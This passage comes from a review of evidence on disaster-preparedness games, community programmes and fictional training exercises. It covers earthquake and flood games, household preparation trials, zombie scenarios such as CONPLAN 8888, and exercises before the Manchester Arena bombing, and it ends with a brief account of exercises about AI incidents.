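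With about 33 people in each group, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the effect size (d) was about 0.7 or more, so Feng and colleagues could have missed a moderate advantage for the game. But a leaflet costs pennies and a virtual reality game needs a headset for every player, so an agency would want a clear advantage before switching.

A 2024 study by Mafuko-Nyandwi and colleagues in the Democratic Republic of Congo, summarised by Heidenreich and colleagues, compared three groups: one played Hazagora, a game about volcanoes, another visited a museum, and a control group did neither. The players and the museum visitors both learned more than the control group, which suggests that spending time on good material matters more than whether the material is a game. Playing had no substantial effect on how people saw the risk, possibly because they already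 took it fairly seriously.

In the one direct comparison of what people learned from games and drills, Çoban and Göktaş taught Turkish schoolchildren about earthquakes with digital games, a drill or ordinary teaching. Heidenreich and colleagues report that the games taught more than ordinary teaching, but the drill taught the most. Pupils may remember instructions better from a drill because they use their own bodies in a real building, with their classmates around them. Drills are also cheap, and most schools in earthquake-prone areas already hold them.

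A second study by Çoban and Göktaş (2022), *Comparison of the digital game, drills, and traditional education methods*, measured how motivated 294 fourth-grade pupils were after learning about earthquakes. Pupils with ordinary teaching were the most motivated and those with the digital game the least, even though motivation is supposed to be a strength of games. The pupils came from only three schools. If each school used one method, the result could reflect a popular teacher or slow computers as much as the game.

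Çakmak and Gün misreport this finding in *Evaluating Multiplayer Game-Based Training for Earthquake Evacuation*, where they list the study as showing that games increased motivation. The mistake is easy to make because people expect games to be motivating, so it is worth checking the original papers. Heidenreich and colleagues mention a better explanation for the disappointing result, which is that a game can look attractive and be good for you without being fun. Other researchers call this "chocolate-covered broccoli".

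Çakmak and Gün reviewed 14 studies of earthquake games and training and found that all the games were for single players. The games therefore leave out the influence of other people. In a real evacuation, people watch each other, follow someone who seems to know the way, or get stuck behind a crowd.

A master's thesis at Istanbul Technical University, *Evaluating the effectiveness of earthquake evacuation training compared to traditional methods* (2026), compared a multiplayer game with a seminar. Both groups got almost every question on the knowledge test right at every stage, so the test couldn't have shown an advantage for either method. The players rated their training as more effective, especially for making decisions, but their ratings are weak evidence that the game worked better because people can enjoy practising a decision without getting better at it.

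### A flood partnership in Cornwall

Heidenreich and colleagues count only one study that reported actual behaviour among the 42 that measured effects on players. That study, *A Serious Game Designed to Explore and Understand the Complexities of Flood Mitigation Options* (2018), describes a game that Khoury and colleagues built about Millbrook, a Cornish village with repeated floods. In 2016 the Westcountry Rivers Trust held a workshop there to explain that better farming on the surrounding land could reduce flooding. Much of the discussion was about the reservoir and the drains instead, so Khoury and colleagues looked for a more convincing way to present the evidence.

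In the game, 45 mm of rain falls on the village in an hour, a storm expected about once in a hundred years. The player chooses high or low spending on drains and one of six farming systems for each of three areas, which gives 432 combinations. With the farming of the time, 108 houses flood, at a cost of £2.6 million. With the best combinations, which protect the soil with cover crops and little or no ploughing, 20 to 22 houses flood and the farms make more money. Doubling the drainage budget makes hardly any difference, which players who had blamed the drains could discover by trying it.

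Twenty-two people played the game and completed the questionnaires properly. Their views moved significantly towards the answers that the game's model supported, and about 70% said they had revised their assumptions. This demonstrates well how feedback can correct a mistaken belief, but players would have learned the wrong lesson just as readily if the model had been wrong.

The organisers had invited 20 Millbrook residents, but only two of the 22 participants lived there. Most of the others were environmental advisers, hydrology students in the Netherlands or neighbours from a street in Southampton. Eleven months later, the two residents had talked to other local people and started a partnership with them to reduce flooding through better land management. The subject had also become a higher priority for the parish council.

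Starting a partnership is a real action and takes more effort than buying bottled water. But the two residents who came were probably already more willing to act than the 18 who didn't. The Trust was also working in the village before the game existed, and there was no similar village without a game for comparison. Khoury and colleagues don't report that any farmer changed a field, so the partnership may not yet have protected any houses. Most plausibly, the game gave two motivated people a clear argument to take to their neighbours. That could be valuable, but it isn't evidence that games make ordinary households prepare.

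### Players three months later

Better evidence on households comes from an Oregon study that isn't in Heidenreich and colleagues' count of behaviour. They do list a 2024 paper on what seems to be the same game, but under intentions. In *Rehearsing Disaster*, Safran, Drake and colleagues (2022) recruited 125 Portland residents aged 18 to 29, an age group that preparedness campaigns tend to miss because they aim at parents and homeowners. Some played a video game for up to 45 minutes. The others searched the web, starting with three links to emergency websites.

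The game was Cascadia 9.0, named after the fault off the Pacific coast. According to Lewis & Clark College's *Shaking Up Disaster Preparedness With Video Games*, the player searches a ruined city for a lost dog called Tsu, short for tsunami, and faces aftershocks, gas leaks and unsafe drinking water. Each main problem has at least three solutions.

| Outcome | Game | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Average time people chose to spend | 31 minutes | 19 minutes |
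| Information that seemed new to them | 64% | 45% |
| Self-efficacy about clean water and human waste, straight afterwards | Larger increase | Smaller increase |
| Steps they said they had taken, after three months | Increased for 6 of 8 actions | Increased for 6 of 8 actions |

Players enjoyed the game more but also found it more frustrating. They chose to spend 12 minutes longer on the subject, which matters because people at home can stop whenever they like. According to Lewis & Clark College, they also downloaded more information immediately afterwards, which is a small action but one they took rather than just promised.

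Three months later, both groups said they had done more to prepare. Safran and colleagues conclude that games can move young adults towards preparedness. That may be true, but web searching seems to have worked about as well and took less time. Although the players' self-efficacy rose more, they didn't report doing more to prepare than the web searchers did.

It's also possible that neither the game nor the search caused the increase. The participants had volunteered for a study about earthquakes, and the researchers had asked them about specific preparations. Those questions could have reminded people to prepare, and some may have exaggerated their preparations to please the researchers. A third group that only answered the questions would have shown how much of the increase came from these effects. The study had about 62 people in each group, so it could also have missed a modest advantage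 of the game over the search.

No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have checked players' emergency supplies at home. Bradley and colleagues' review shows that this can be studied, since researchers had already measured household preparations after discussion groups and village training that involved no games.

### Practising a response and buying supplies

Games should work better for some actions than for others. A person who takes cover in a virtual office practises noticing the shaking, resisting the urge to run and picking a safe place, which is most of what a real earthquake requires. The real action takes seconds and costs nothing, and the shaking itself is the reminder to do it.

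A player who chooses bottled water in a game has practised only the easiest part of storing it. Days later, with nothing to remind them of the game, they still have to buy the water, find space for it and replace it when it goes out of date. Games should therefore improve what people do during an emergency more than what they buy beforehand.

The results from Portland partly fit this idea. Erik Nilsen, a psychologist who designed the experiments, told Lewis & Clark College that players seemed to best remember the problems they had to solve through a series of actions. Players also gained more confidence than web searchers about finding water and dealing with waste, which are tasks with several steps.

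However, people who know the right response don't always follow it, even in a game. The software in the Istanbul thesis recorded every move. Players who had answered all the knowledge questions correctly still tried to move hundreds of times when they should have been holding still under cover, and all of them tried to leave before the shaking stopped. The thesis attributes this to stress, but some of it could be people fidgeting with the controls, and there were apparently only nine players. Even so, it's a strong reason not to substitute a written test for watching what people do.

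Nobody seems to have tested directly whether games improve what people do in an emergency more than what they buy to prepare for one. Feng and colleagues measured what people knew and how confident they felt, not how they behaved in a later drill. They describe an experiment on aircraft emergencies in which people who trained in virtual reality remembered more safety advice than people who read the seat-pocket card. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people would follow the advice in a real emergency.

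People can also forget a practised response, whereas stored water needs only an occasional check. An earthquake may come ten years after someone plays the game, when they have forgotten most of it. Schools repeat their drills for this reason, and people could replay a short game every year.

The best way to get players to store supplies may be to make the real task part of the game. Cascadia 9.0 partly does this by letting players download instructions for a two-bucket toilet. A designer could also pause the story until the player has filled a clean bottle from the kitchen tap. Some players would cheat, but the others would finish the game with at least one bottle of water.

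## Programmes whose effect on household preparation was measured

Some preparedness programmes already make real preparation part of the lesson. In one, participants photographed their own bookcases and smoke alarms for homework, then returned to learn how to fix any problems. These programmes are mostly serious, and researchers have followed up by asking people what they had done or, occasionally, by checking in person. They are a useful benchmark for playful messages because an agency could spend the money for a cartoon on classes, home visits or cash rewards instead.

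### The average effect

*Social support, educational, and behavioral modification interventions for improving household disaster preparedness* (Amberson, Heagele and colleagues, 2024) reviews 17 studies with 6,149 participants. The programmes ranged from a computer kiosk in a hospital waiting room to three-day workshops in Haiti and Nepal. The comparison groups received either nothing or publicly available information, such as leaflets and mass media campaigns.

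In six randomised trials, with 1,343 participants in total, researchers scored people on a list of preparedness behaviours. The average effect was 0.53 on the same scale as d (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.91). This means the average person in a programme did more to prepare than about 70% of the comparison group, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 82%. By comparison, dramas and similar formats had an average effect of only 0.16 on health behaviour.

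Amberson and colleagues nevertheless rate the certainty of their result as very low, the lowest of four grades. They judged nine of the 12 randomised trials in the review to have a high risk of bias. In Haiti, for example, the people who ran the workshops also collected the answers afterwards. The results also varied. Three of the six trials showed no clear effect, and the other three showed effects of 0.91 to 0.95. The figure of 0.53 averages programmes that worked well with programmes that may not have worked at all, so it is a poor prediction for any new programme.

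Only two of the six trials were about floods or earthquakes. One was about preparing for war, and the other three tested safety planning for women facing violence from a partner, which included steps such as hiding money and agreeing a code with family. Amberson and colleagues include the safety-planning trials because partner violence kills many people and calls for similar preparations. The review's encouraging result for packed bags comes from two of the safety-planning trials. A woman in danger at home has a far more pressing reason to pack a bag than someone who might be flooded one day, so the result doesn't show that a flood campaign could get people to pack one.

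### Why the result for supplies is almost useless

Amberson and colleagues report an odds ratio of 6.12 for having supplies, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 284.37. The odds are the share of people who have supplies divided by the share who don't, and the odds ratio is the odds in the programme groups divided by the odds in the comparison groups. In the comparison groups, 18% of people had supplies, so the odds were 0.18/0.82, or about 0.22. Multiplying by 6.12 gives odds of 1.34, so about 57% of people in the programmes would have supplies.

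That would be an excellent result, but the same calculation gives 3% at the lower end of the interval and 98% at the upper end. The interval is therefore too wide to show whether hardly anyone or nearly everyone would have supplies after the programme.

The interval is so wide because it comes from two trials, one with factory workers in Iran and the other with Latino residents of Los Angeles. One showed no effect and the other showed a large one. The method treats them as two examples of the many programmes that agencies could run, and two results that far apart can't show where the average lies. Recruiting thousands more people to both trials would narrow the interval only a little, so researchers need more trials.

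Amberson and colleagues write that programmes "appear to not affect" supplies, but their data don't justify that conclusion, and the average effect remains unknown. The effect on knowledge is also uncertain, averaging 0.96 with an interval from −0.15 to 2.08. The programmes may well have taught people a great deal, but the results of the four trials behind that average varied too much to establish this.

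### Discussion groups in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles trial is more informative on its own than averaged with the other trial. In *Improving Latino disaster preparedness using social networks*, Eisenman and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned 231 Latino residents of Los Angeles County either to attend a *platica*, a small-group discussion led by a health promoter from the community, or to receive culturally adapted materials by post.

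According to Amberson and colleagues, both groups got the same pamphlets, along with a shopping list for an emergency kit and cards for writing down a family communication plan. The discussion groups also heard a talk and practised some of the steps. Bradley and colleagues say the session lasted one hour. Three months later, 187 people completed a checklist of what they had at home. For each item, the table covers only people who lacked it at the start.

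| Item reported after three months | Discussion group | Mailed materials |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency water | 93.3% | 66.7% |
| Emergency food | 91.7% | 60.6% |
| Family communication plan | 70.4% | 42.3% |

The discussions had an advantage of 27 to 31 percentage points on all three, which is large for an hour's discussion. But in Amberson and colleagues' analysis of the same trial, people from the discussion groups were no more likely to have stored medicines (24% against 29%), and the differences for torches, radios and first aid kits could easily be due to chance. Medicines are harder to stockpile than water, partly because people may need a prescription.

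The discussion groups' advantage looks smaller in the overall scores. Bradley and colleagues report that the average score rose from 38% to 76% in the discussion groups and from 29% to 52% in the mailed group. The discussion groups finished 24 percentage points ahead, but they had started 9 points ahead, so they gained 15 points more than the mailed group.

Even this could be too high. Amberson and colleagues reported that 29% of the discussion group dropped out before the follow-up, compared with 16% of the mailed group. If the people who dropped out had done less to prepare, the results overstate how well the discussions worked.

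The checklist also relied on people's own reports, and British households greatly overstated their water supplies on a similar checklist. Both Los Angeles groups may have exaggerated, but people who had spent an hour with a friendly health promoter may have been more reluctant to admit that they had done nothing.

The mailed materials may also have worked well. Two thirds of the people in that group who had no water at the start reported having some three months later. But as in the Portland game trial, the researchers' questions may have prompted some of this.

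*Using the Precaution Adoption Process model to describe a disaster preparedness intervention*, a later article on the trial, reports that the participants had low incomes and that the researchers recruited them through respondent-driven sampling, in which people recruit others they know. Friends in different groups could have passed on what they learned, which would make the discussions look less effective than they were. The result is encouraging for households with little money, but groups of strangers might respond less well.

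### Home checks in Seattle and Izmir

Helene Joffe of University College London and colleagues sent people to look inside participants' homes. They recruited about 100 people from each of two districts in Seattle and did the same in Izmir, Turkey. In each city, participants from one district attended a programme called Fix-it, while those from the other served as the control group. Because the researchers chose the districts instead of assigning people at random, other differences between the districts could have affected the results.

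Fix-it consisted of two three-hour workshops on nine cheap tasks, such as securing bookcases and televisions, testing smoke alarms, clearing exits and moving any pictures that hung above the bed. Renters could do them too. At the first workshop, participants watched survivors' stories, discussed their own experiences and played Beat the Quake, the game that Tanes had tested with students. Their homework was to send in photographs of their homes. At the second, they discussed the photographs, watched experts secure furniture and tried the tools themselves.

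A member of the recruitment agency toured each home with a checklist before the workshops and again one week, three months and twelve months after them. Two people checked a small sample of homes and agreed reasonably well. Participants' answers generally matched what the visitor saw, but the match was not significant for whether the computer was secure, the exits were clear or anything hung above a bed or sofa. Those are simple questions, so researchers should be cautious about self-reports of anything more complicated.

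One week after the Seattle workshops, the participants had improved significantly more than the control group. By three months, both groups were better prepared than at the start and no longer differed significantly. Over the full year, the workshop groups in both cities improved, but the control groups also changed their behaviour. The workshop groups made bigger gains in earthquake preparedness in Izmir and in fire preparedness in Seattle.

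Joffe and colleagues suggest that the home visits caused the control group's improvement. A visitor who checks the smoke alarm and looks behind the bookcase gives the householder a strong hint about what to do, and the householder knows someone will be back. In Seattle, the more anxious members of the control group improved more, which fits this explanation.

Outside events are another possibility. In *Face-to-face interventions increase household preparedness for disasters*, Joffe notes that Turkey had a coup during the study and that a major article warned of a devastating earthquake near Seattle. The article came out in July 2015, about two months before the Seattle workshops, so some of its effect should already have appeared in the first home visits. But people may have kept talking about it for months. A third group visited only at the end would have helped separate the effect of repeated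 visits from that of the news.

If the visits did cause the improvement, they could be more efficient than the workshops. A firefighter already in someone's home to fit a smoke alarm could check the bookcase in a few minutes, whereas the workshops took six hours. The researchers also paid each Seattle participant $250 for attending the workshops and completing the first two assessments, or $100 for the assessments alone. Far fewer people might attend if an agency didn't pay them.

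### Threat, cash and motivation in Israel

In a 2019 online trial, Bodas, Siman-Tov and colleagues compared ways of motivating people to prepare for war. Amberson and colleagues describe the 381 participants as Jewish adults in Israel. In the threat group, 110 people read about a possible future war and watched a video about the 2006 war in Lebanon. Another 100 were offered cash for completing household preparations, and 101 received material meant to strengthen their own motivation. Two control groups had 35 people each.

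Two weeks later, participants reported what they had done. Bodas and colleagues found that the intervention had a significant effect on reported preparedness. This overall effect means that the groups didn't all improve equally, but it doesn't show whether cash or fear worked better. With about 100 people in each of the three main groups, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between any two of them only if it was about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

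The review can't settle the question either, because Amberson and colleagues merged four of the five groups and compared them with the remaining 35 people. So they seem to have counted one of the original control groups as an intervention, probably the one that watched a civil defence animation. Merging the groups suits a review of whether programmes work in general, but it hides the difference in effect between paying people and frightening them.

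*The Dark Side of the (Preparedness) Moon* (2019) makes a reasonable case for trying rewards. It argues that people who live under frequent threat stop responding to reminders of it, and suggests external incentives instead. That seems plausible for Israel, where another video about war could add little to what people already know. But a video about flooding might tell people something new in a British town that hasn't flooded for decades.

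Cash also makes self-reports less reliable, since it gives people a reason to say they have done the task. An agency offering money would need to ask for a photograph or a receipt. Two weeks is long enough to find out whether people go shopping, but not whether they replace the water when it expires and the payments have stopped. Amberson and colleagues also rated the trial at high risk of bias because many people dropped out, and those who hadn't prepared were probably more likely to drop out.

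### Which ingredients matter

The three programmes have several ingredients in common, although the Israeli one had no meetings.

| | Los Angeles | Seattle and Izmir | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific task | Kit shopping list and family plan | Nine jobs around the home | Household preparations for war |
| Practice | Trying some of the steps | Game, homework and handling tools | Online material only |
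| Help or reward | Printed materials | Expert advice and small prizes | Cash for one group |
| Other people | Small group and health promoter | Neighbours and experts | None in person |
| Follow-up | After three months | Home visits for up to a year | After two weeks |
| Measure of outcome | Self-reported checklist | Checklist completed by a visitor, plus a survey | Self-report |

The evidence doesn't show which of these components increased preparation. The Los Angeles trial comes closest, because both groups had the same printed materials. Its result suggests that the discussion hour helped, but the hour combined a talk, practice, a trusted local person and the company of others. Fix-it combined even more components, including a game, so its results are not evidence that the game itself helped. Amberson and colleagues planned to compare subgroups of studies but had too few studies.

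Personal contact alone may not be enough. *The Effectiveness of Two Interventions for Improving Knowledge of Emergency Preparedness* reports a randomised trial with people on the World Trade Center Health Registry, which tracks the health of people exposed to the September 2001 attacks. Some received a brochure in the post and others a phone call. The average score rose from about 5.5 to 6.5 out of 10, with no significant difference between the two groups. A phone call is cheaper than a class, but there is little reason to pay for one if it works no better than a brochure. Perhaps the Los Angeles groups helped because people heard their neighbours agree to do the same thing.

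Amberson and colleagues describe a 2007 trial by Gielen that tested personalised advice on parents in a hospital waiting room. The parents answered questions at a computer kiosk, then half got a colourful report tailored to their answers and the rest got a general one. The tailored report improved parents' knowledge, but that doesn't show that it made their homes safer.

Handing out supplies is the most direct approach. The workshop in Nepal gave each participant a kit, along with three days of stories, discussion and training. A free kit equips families who can't afford one, which jokes and discussion can't do. But counting kits afterwards would mainly show that the programme delivered them. It would be more useful to check a year later whether the family still had the kit and knew where it was.

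The same problem affects an impressive result from Iran. Bradley and colleagues describe a three-month programme in flood-prone villages in which local teams trained residents, mapped the risks and ran evacuation drills. Researchers surveyed more than 1,100 people in the programme area before and after. The odds of having taken steps such as storing supplies or holding an evacuation drill were between 6 and 50 times higher afterwards, while in the comparison area they changed much less. Since drills were part of the programme, a rise in drills shows that the organisers carried it out. The supplies are better evidence that households changed what they did for themselves, although the researchers didn't assign the villages at random.

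A fire service could randomly assign households to receive a leaflet alone, a leaflet and a home visit, a leaflet and a class, or all three, and then inspect every home once at the end. Comparing the four groups would show what the visit and the class each added.

### Cost and scale

Amberson and colleagues treated mass campaigns as a control condition, so the 0.53 is what a programme added to whatever people had already picked up from leaflets, websites and television. That figure is consistent with the campaigns having a large effect, a small one or none. The researchers recommend evaluating mass media separately, by tracking whole populations over time.

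A fair comparison also has to include cost and reach, because a campaign with a tiny effect on each household can compete with a very good class. Suppose, using invented costs, that a one-hour discussion for ten people who have no emergency water costs $200. If it has the 27-point advantage reported in Los Angeles, it produces 2.7 more households with water than a mailing would, at about $74 each. A campaign that costs $1 million and reaches five million households would have to persuade about 13,500 of them, or 0.27%, to match that. If people in the discussion groups exaggerated and the real advantage was half as large, the campaign would need to persuade only 0.14%.

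But if 20% of households would have stored water anyway, an agency would need a randomised trial with about 350,000 households in each group to confirm that the campaign raised that share by 0.27 percentage points, whereas it can test a class with a few hundred people. An agency that chooses the campaign must therefore accept much more uncertainty about whether it has any effect.

Classes are hard to expand. Reaching a million people in groups of ten would take 100,000 sessions, and many people wouldn't come. Agencies can reduce the cost by using existing staff and meetings. In *A Home Disaster Preparedness Intervention Study with Korean American Residents*, nurses trained community health workers to teach two one-hour classes in New York, using the city's booklet in Korean. The control group received a short guide after the second round of questions, so no one was left without advice.

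Bradley and colleagues also describe a Japanese programme that added six 15-minute sessions to ordinary antenatal classes. The share of women who had discussed a communication plan with their family rose from 20% to 43%, and the share who had secured furniture rose from 33% to 49%. These figures may be too optimistic, because the researchers decided after collecting the data to analyse only first-time mothers with no experience of a disaster, and the results cover just 99 of the 993 women who attended. But the women were already coming to the classes, so the sessions took little extra time.

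Amberson and colleagues found no study that measured harm from a programme, such as distress or spending that a family couldn't afford. Home visits might worry anxious people, and a long shopping list could embarrass someone who can't afford the items. Mass campaigns could do the same to more people, with no health promoter present to notice.

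## Fictional scenarios in training for professionals

Employers can require soldiers, nurses and emergency planners to attend training, so a zombie story used there doesn't have to attract an audience the way the CDC's blog post did. Trainers use impossible emergencies such as zombie outbreaks because nobody can take them as a threat against a real country or as criticism of a real agency. They also use them to focus attention on the work that almost any disaster requires, such as supplying clean water, deciding which patients to treat first and settling who is in command.

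### The US military's zombie plan

The best-known example is U.S. Strategic Command's *CONPLAN 8888* (2011), a military contingency plan in standard format for defending humanity against zombies. According to the Hoover Institution's *CONPLAN 8888 (Counter-Zombie Dominance), 2011 April* (2011), junior officers wrote it while learning the US military's formal planning process.

The trainers insist in a disclaimer that the plan "was not actually designed as a joke". While teaching the planning process in 2009 and 2010, they had found by accident that writing a zombie survival plan was a good way to learn it. A military college used fictional scenarios about "Tunisia" and "Nigeria", and the trainers worried about the political fallout if the public mistook one for a real plan, so they chose a scenario so impossible that nobody could make that mistake.

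Much of the plan is absurd. It covers eight kinds of zombie, including vegetarian ones that ignore people but eat their crops. But the officers still had to deal with problems that could arise in a real pandemic or nuclear accident. If the water supply fails, people may have to collect rain, because streams could carry the infection. Bases lock down for 30 days before teams go out to check whether the area is safe. Russia and China might mistake the preparations for the start of a war, so American commanders have to reassure them. In the last phase, troops help the surviving civil authorities restore basic services.

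Planning against zombies also leaves out some of the hardest problems. The officers note that the law barely restricts attacks on zombies, whereas real commanders have to protect civilians and face opponents who can bargain, deceive or surrender. Zombies are therefore better for teaching the planning procedure than judgement about an enemy. The trainers' impression was that students enjoyed the lessons and explored the basic concepts very effectively, but they give no test scores and no comparison with students who planned for Nigeria.

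### What fiction protects and what it leaves out

Fiction can make a sensitive subject easier to discuss. Jennifer Trivedi, an anthropologist at the University of Delaware, invented a zombie role-playing game for students, many of whom hope to work in emergency management. The players must decide who counts as human and who deserves help. Her colleague AR Siders told the University of Delaware's magazine that it is safer to talk about discrimination against mutants than about a kind that may have hurt someone in the room.

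Organisers can also avoid blame without monsters by leaving out the names of real institutions. *Crisis Preparedness Exercise on Rift Valley Fever Introduction into Europe* (Pediconi, D'Albenzio and colleagues, 2022) describes an online exercise for 27 officials from nine countries. In the scenario, infected mosquitoes arrive in Croatia on a cargo ship. The organisers asked the officials not to refer to specific authorities or laws.

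The officials rated the exercise 4.4 out of 5 on average overall, but only 3.6 for its usefulness in their daily work. Some suggested that future exercises should take more account of each country's laws and ways of making decisions. The lower score may partly reflect the use of a disease that Europe doesn't currently have. But if officials can't refer to their real ministry, the exercise won't reveal problems there, such as having nobody on call at weekends.

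A drill with an imaginary hazard can expose real weaknesses in an emergency plan. The University of Michigan's *Zombie apocalypse becomes IPE* (2017) describes how Washtenaw County's health department used a zombie drill with students to test its response plan. The zombies stood in for a natural disaster, an outbreak or an attack with biological weapons.

### Zombies in the classroom

Medical teachers have collected more data, though mostly on how much students like the training. *The Zombie Virus Pandemic*, by Jackson, Shen and Peters, describes an exercise held in 2018 and 2020 for 284 first-year medical students in North Carolina. The students spent two and a half hours investigating a virus that made people bleed and become aggressive. They interviewed actors playing friends and relatives of the infected, questioned clinicians and studied data on the outbreak. Near the end, each team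 had to decide who should get a scarce resource that improved patients' chances of survival.

In surveys after the exercise, 90% of respondents in 2018 and 83% in 2020 found it quite or extremely enjoyable, and more than 95% in both years found it intellectually stimulating. But only 47% of students answered the 2018 survey and 32% the 2020 survey, so about 98 of the 284 students, or 35%, said they had enjoyed it. Many of the others probably did too, but students who enjoyed it most may have been more likely to respond.

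The teams' written reports are better evidence because they show what students did with the material. Jackson and colleagues analysed 20 reports from 2018 and found that students had combined ideas from virology, public health and ethics. Sixteen teams prioritised the patients most likely to benefit from the scarce resource, and ten prioritised health workers. But the advice on containing the virus was mostly about hospitals and less about the wider community.

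Some teams became so absorbed in identifying the virus that they neglected the ethical question. One student partly blamed the "drama" of the case. The zombies may have distracted them, as a very funny joke can, but an ordinary mystery virus might have done the same. The study had no comparison group investigating an ordinary virus.

In *Why Zombies Crave Brains*, Henson and Popovich randomly assigned 227 students at two West Virginia colleges to either a zombie-themed or an ordinary short lecture on essential fatty acids, which are plentiful in the brain. In the zombie version, zombies eat brains because these fats relieve the pain of decomposing. Across both groups, the average score on a five-question test rose from 42% before the lecture to 86% immediately after it, then fell to 70% four weeks later. The groups' scores didn't differ significantly on either test after the lecture.

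Henson and Popovich also report that scores rose by 138% in the group that had the zombie lecture and by 77% in the other group. Both groups finished at about the same level, so the zombie group's larger rise reflects a lower starting score. The percentages imply that it started at roughly 36% and the other group at 48%. Students with lower scores have more room to improve, and luck matters a lot on a test with five questions.

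The experiment had about 75 students in each group after four weeks, so it could have missed a small benefit. The students also expected a test, which may have kept both groups attentive and reduced any effect of the zombies. Still, the zombie lecture took 17.5 minutes and the ordinary one 14, so a teacher would need some benefit to justify the extra time. Henson and Popovich reasonably conclude that teachers who enjoy such references can use them without harming learning.

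### What satisfaction scores cannot show

*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) applies Kirkpatrick's model to emergency training. The model separates four outcomes: whether people liked the training, what they learned, whether they behaved differently afterwards, and whether their organisation performed better. Satisfaction scores measure only the first. Someone can enjoy an exercise and learn nothing, or dislike it because it exposed a mistake that they then learn to avoid.

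People who feel prepared after training may not perform better in a real emergency. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that an exercise had left them better prepared for a health emergency, but they hadn't yet faced one. In *Preparing medical students for a pandemic*, Ashcroft, Byrne and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies of disaster training. Of these, 18 measured knowledge and 10 measured skills, but none checked whether the training improved patient care.

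### How a tabletop exercise can change an institution

An exercise can have a lasting effect even if the participants forget it, as long as it leads their institution to change a plan or buy equipment. The cheapest kind is usually a tabletop exercise, in which officials or staff discuss how they would respond to an invented emergency.

Suppose a hospital holds an exercise about a cyberattack. The facilitator announces that every computer has failed and asks the duty manager to call in more nurses. The manager decides to use the staff phone list, then realises that it's on the computers. A notetaker records the problem. After the exercise, the hospital gives a named person two weeks to print the list and makes them responsible for updating it every month. Three months later, someone arrives unannounced at night and asks the duty manager to call in staff without using a computer. If the manager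 can't find the list, the hospital still has the problem, even if someone has marked it as solved.

The phone list would be just as unavailable if the scenario blamed zombies for cutting the cables as it would be with a realistic cause. An exercise can therefore use an impossible scenario, but the hospital, its plan and its staff have to be real. The officers who wrote CONPLAN 8888 may have become better planners, but they weren't correcting a plan that anyone intended to use.

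Many institutions stop after recording the problem. Skryabina and colleagues note that exercises and real incidents keep producing the same lessons, which suggests that organisations often don't act on them. The researchers also distinguish between fixing one fault and questioning the policy behind it. For example, the hospital could print its phone list without asking why nobody had planned to work without computers.

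Research on exercises has a similar weakness. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies for advice on how to run exercises. Ten of the studies described a single exercise, and only six contained enough information to meet more than half of the quality criteria. Chambers and colleagues describe research on how exercises affect performance in real emergencies as underdeveloped. *From Preparedness to Documented Operational Readiness*, a review of European health preparedness, collected 21 observations about exercises and learning. Seven included evidence from a completed exercise, and only one included evidence from a real event.

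### Two exercises before the Manchester Arena bombing

Few hospitals face a mass-casualty attack soon after practising for one, but those in Greater Manchester did in 2017. On 22 March, 108 health staff, mainly commanders, took part in Exercise Elsa, a tabletop exercise with about 400 imaginary casualties. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, staff practised in real time for an attack on Manchester airport with 187 imaginary casualties. Both exercises used a new plan that set in advance how many patients each hospital would take. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed hospital treatment.

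Skryabina and colleagues surveyed 86 health workers, nearly all of whom had responded to the Manchester bombing. The 36 who had recently taken part in an exercise felt better prepared by their training than the other 50 (3.61 against 3.06, a Cohen's d of about 0.7). But they didn't rate their performance significantly higher, and were about as likely to say their role had been clear (92% against 90%).

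The exercises may still have improved the response. Staff who had missed them worked alongside colleagues who had attended, and everyone followed the same plan, so comparing the two groups would miss much of any benefit to the hospital as a whole.

Interviews with 21 responders give a better idea of what changed. One said the decision to use the new plan that night depended on how well it had worked in Socrates. Ambulance controllers didn't have to phone round the hospitals to ask how many patients they could take. Another responder had learned to keep space in the operating theatre for head injuries, and believed this saved lives. Staff had also fixed some basic problems with supplying blood that the exercises had revealed.

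Of the 28 respondents who attended Socrates, the live exercise, 24 said it had made a difference to their ability to respond, compared with 5 of the 13 who attended Elsa, the tabletop exercise. Practising the real tasks may work better than talking about them. But Elsa was mainly for commanders, who do different work, and 13 people are too few for a reliable comparison.

Skryabina and colleagues overstate their results when they call them "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. The results come from what responders remembered, and people who valued the exercises may have been more willing to take part. Several of the researchers worked for Public Health England, which had helped with the exercises. Nobody compared patients' survival with survival in a city that hadn't practised. Even so, a specific account of a corrected fault is more convincing than a high satisfaction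 score, because colleagues or hospital records could contradict the account.

The exercises were also useful partly because they were realistic. One responder pointed out that the number of casualties in the exercise was very similar to the number on the night. A zombie scenario could have tested how the region distributes patients, but it would have taught surgeons less about blast injuries. The training may also have helped because it was recent. Another responder, who had panicked for a few minutes and then followed an action card, wasn't sure they would have coped so well six months after the training.

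### Exercises about AI

Organisations have also started running exercises about invented AI incidents that they consider possible. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held a four-hour exercise with companies about a security incident involving an AI system, and it later held a second one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, a simulated crisis that the US research organisation RAND ran four times with different players. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about governments and companies competing to build advanced AI.

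| Exercise | Players | What the organisers recorded | Plans changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, two exercises | About 150 AI specialists from government, industry and international partners | Lessons about sharing information on AI incidents | New playbook |
| Robot Insurgency, four runs | 17 current or former officials and 33 analysts | Questions, capabilities and plans that players raised | No known change |
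| Intelligence Rising, 43 games | Usually 8 to 12 per game, many working or training in AI | Reflections of three facilitators | No known change |

The CISA exercises are the clearest case of an AI exercise affecting an institution's plans. CISA's playbook explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and what the agency may do with it. The agency was already working on the playbook at the time of the first exercise, so the exercises influenced its contents but didn't prompt it. Lucas, a participant, wrote in *Thoughts* that the exercise was valuable but that "information sharing" was too broad a problem, because companies' needs depend on who is sharing what with whom. Another exercise, in which companies use the playbook, could test whether they now share the right information faster.

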